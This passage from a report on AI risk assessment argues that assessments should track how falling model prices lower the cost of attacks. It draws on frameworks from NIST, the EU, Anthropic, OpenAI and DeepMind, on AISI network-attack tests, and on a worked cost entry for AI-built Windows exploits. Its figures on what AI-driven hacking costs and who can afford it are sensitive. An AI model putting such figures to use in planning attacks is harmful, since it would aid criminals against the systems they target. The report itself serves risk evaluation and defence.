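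NIST suggests that developers keep a record comparing past risk predictions with the effects that similar models actually had. If developers did this for every prediction, the record would include correct dismissals too, which would help with the problem of remembering only the failed ones.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree that assessments should cover, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the computing resources available when people use the model. Those resources matter because the same model can do more with more computing. The chapter also lists forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and computing use among the evidence a developer may gather. Those forecasts are most of what an assessor needs to estimate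 the rate at which costs decline, although neither provision mentions the price of an attack.

### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons by who could act. One threshold covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. These definitions reflect who can pay, but the policy doesn't discuss how the cost of an attack might fall or when a poorer group could do what the well-funded team does.

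The policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic covers lesser harms, such as most fraud, in other documents. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If an existing model became much cheaper, that alone would not require an extra analysis, though it could enable as many new attackers as a better model would.

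OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses cost to help decide which harms to track. A harm has to be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or for that cost with the tools of about 2021. But the framework's thresholds describe abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, because it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model could meet that description whether it needed $100 or $1 million per exploit.

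OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the score of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. The company responded by planning for abilities its models didn't yet have, treating each new model as though it could reach "High", the level below Critical. An assessor could treat cost the same way, by planning for the price expected at the end of the period the assessment covers.

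The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included a level for models that cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. The September 2025 version defined that level by expected harm instead. A cost threshold is easier to measure, but it needs a fixed starting date from which to measure the reduction. At the 13-fold annual decline that Epoch AI found, AI prices fall tenfold in about 11 months, even if models gain no new capabilities.

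### Comparing a model with existing tools

Many assessments ask only what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which concerns open-weight models. An assessor has to:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
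3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could deal with that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that the research available at the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk of most of the misuses they examined. Measuring marginal risk prevents the common mistake of blaming a model for something a search engine or a video editor already makes easy. It would have worked well for political deepfakes in 2024, when cheapfakes, which are made without AI, served the same purpose.

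A model's marginal risk depends on prices that change. If a model can produce a convincing fake for $500 and an editor can produce an equally useful one for $50, the model adds little risk. But if the model's price falls fivefold a year and the editor's stays the same, the model becomes cheaper after about 17 months. If an assessment records only "no significant marginal risk", its readers have no way to notice that the comparison has changed.

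Repeating the comparison doesn't always fix this, because the existing tools soon include last year's models. Suppose an assessor objects only to a model that cuts the cost of an attack by at least half. Four successive releases that each cut it by 30% would all pass, although together they reduce it to 24% of the original (0.7^4). OpenAI avoids this with its 2021 baseline. Anthropic does something similar for new biological and chemical weapons, giving a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

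Anthropic uses "marginal risk" in a different sense, for the argument that its own models add little to the risk from other companies' models. A changing baseline affects that comparison even more, so Anthropic's policy adds conditions when the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The company must analyse its competitors' models, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

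Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues could answer that their framework already has room for falling costs, because an assumption about prices belongs in the sixth step. They could add that a forecast must also cover defenders' tools, which get cheaper too. Both replies are sound, and the framework is worth keeping, but it needs a date and a price forecast. The forecast matters most for the open-weight models they were writing about. A company that sells access to a model can repeat the comparison and restrict access later, but NIST notes that a developer has very few ways to undo the release of a model's weights.

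### How much to spend on a test

Capability testers also make an assumption about cost when they decide how much computing the model may use. NIST suggests that they record or control their spending so that a test can approximate what an attacker would pay. It also asks them to allow for any difference between their own resources and an attacker's.

The token limit can greatly change a model's results. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AISI tested models on a 32-step simulated network attack. With 10 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens, which required no extra skill from the operator, improved models' results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

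AISI estimates that 100 million tokens of Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 10 million cost about $8.50. The 10-million-token test shows what an attacker gets today for $8.50 per network. The 100-million-token test shows roughly what the attacker will get for the same money once prices have fallen tenfold, which takes 11 months at a 13-fold annual decline and 17 months at a fivefold one. Either sum is trivial for one attack, but a criminal who wants to try 10,000 networks would pay $85,000 with the smaller token budget and $850,000 with the larger.

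The larger test probably understates what the attacker will be able to do by then, because newer models also do more with each token. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged only 1.7 steps at the same limit of 10 million tokens.

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how testers with a small budget can miss a danger altogether. If one $20 run in 1,000 finds the serious flaw, a test capped at $500 has about a 2.5% chance of finding it, and the tester will very likely report that the model can't find it. An attacker with $500 could afford the full $20,000 search after 2.3 years if costs fell fivefold a year, or after 1.4 years if they fell 13-fold a year.

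Testers should report results at several budgets, including one well above what the relevant attackers can afford. Results at the highest budget are still an imperfect guide to future risk, because they don't show what a better model will do.

Anthropic's first policy specified some of this numerically. It set a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next danger threshold, and required testers to use 1% of the model's training compute to get the best performance out of it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer. That is reasonable, but a reader can check a number more easily than an informal estimate, and can also calculate how long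 a numerical margin will last. If the cost of an attack fell fivefold a year, a sixfold margin would last about 13 months, or eight months if the cost fell 13-fold a year.

### A model entry

An assessment that relies on cost should record enough detail for someone else to update it. The entry below does this for the Windows exploits that Mythos Preview built in Xiao and colleagues' 2026 tests. The attacker of interest is a hobbyist who can spend $100.

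| What to record | Entry as of December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Cost today, with date and source | About $2,000 in model fees per working exploit (Xiao and colleagues, June 2026) |
| Cost by step | Finding a way to trigger the flaw: about $120. Building the exploit: about $2,000. Test system, access to the victim's machine and avoiding detection: unknown |
| Who can pay | Established criminal groups now; the hobbyist not yet |
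| Annual decline factor | 2, 5, 13 or 40, equally likely |
| Crossing date for the hobbyist | October 2030, April 2028, August 2027 or April 2027, in the same order |
| Time defences need | 11 days before Microsoft's Autopatch service forces a restart; one year to move to a faster schedule (assumed) |
| Events that trigger a review | An open-weight model builds such an exploit; someone sells them for under $100; a new test gives a price below $500 |
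| Next review if none of these happens | June 2027 |

Each crossing date is June 2026 plus the time the cost takes to fall 20-fold, from $2,000 to $100. Defences need a year, so the latest date to start work is one year before the crossing date. For the two fastest rates, that date was in April or August 2026 and has passed. An organisation that starts in December 2026 will finish in December 2027. According to the entry, there is a 50% chance that the barrier will have fallen by then.

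The entry has no crossing date for criminal groups because they could always afford $2,000, but they lacked access to a good enough model. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's simulated networks are a good reason to test whether it can build these exploits, though they don't prove that it can.

The decline rates are the least certain numbers in the table because they come from AI prices in general. For software engineering, the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues was consistent with no decline, in which case the cost would never fall far enough for the hobbyist. The steps with unknown costs could also delay the date. If getting into each victim's machine costs $50, the cost of the exploit has to fall to $50 instead of $100, which adds about five months at a fivefold annual decline.

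It is also easy to define "who can pay" too narrowly, because an exploit is reusable. A developer who spends $2,000 on one can recover the money by selling copies to 20 hobbyists for $100 each. This would lower the cost barrier even if the price of computing didn't change, so the table lists a sale among the events that trigger a review.

Risk assessments already normally include events that trigger a new evaluation of capabilities. Framework text from METR (2025), partly derived from the EU code, calls for trigger points throughout development and deployment, some for lighter evaluations and some for fuller ones. An assessor could add a price as another trigger with almost no extra work.

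### The cost of warning too early

An assessor who expects every barrier to fall soon will make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risk. The usual example is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November.

Critics thought the danger did not justify the secrecy. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Hugh Zhang argued in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that people had learned to cope with Photoshop because everyone knew what it could do, and that openness would help them cope with generated text in the same way.

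The barrier was also weak, since a propaganda agency could have reproduced the model at any time during the nine months that researchers waited for it. In August 2019, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original three months later, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

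In 2026 Lambert still cited the faded alarm over GPT-2 as a reason to doubt the alarm over Mythos Preview. When no harm follows a warning, people find the next one less persuasive, even if it concerns a much more capable model.

A warning is supposed to come before the harm, so the absence of misuse in the first nine months doesn't show that the warning was wrong. Networks of fake accounts were posting chatbot text by 2023. OpenAI makes a similar case for its Preparedness Framework. It first published the framework in December 2023, well before models approached the dangerous levels, so that it could plan what to do. The first model to reach the Critical level came almost three years later.

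The SHA-1 case is stronger evidence that lead time is useful. Browser makers' deadline for dropping SHA-1 came more than four years after Walker's warning and just before the first public collision. If everyone had waited for proof of an affordable attack, they would have started replacing SHA-1 after the attack was already possible.

Lead time is useful only if defenders can act on it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help defenders fix flaws before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. NIST cautions that defenders adopt tools slowly and that many old systems can no longer receive patches. If a warning arrives four years before the harm and the defence takes one year, people may stop believing the warning in the three years before they need to act.

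How early to act also depends on what acting costs. Suppose faster patching costs an organisation $100,000 a year and would prevent $1 million of losses in a year when cheap exploits are available. The patching is worth paying for once the chance of such a year exceeds 10%. At exactly 10%, it will prove unnecessary in about nine years out of ten, and each of those years will look like a false alarm unless the assessor published the probability beforehand. Withholding a model from researchers costs much more than patching faster, so only a higher probability or a larger harm would justify it.

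The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens. It limits this argument to models that a company offers through its own servers and can withdraw. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it when early misuse appears, so before release the developer has to estimate how cheap misuse will become.
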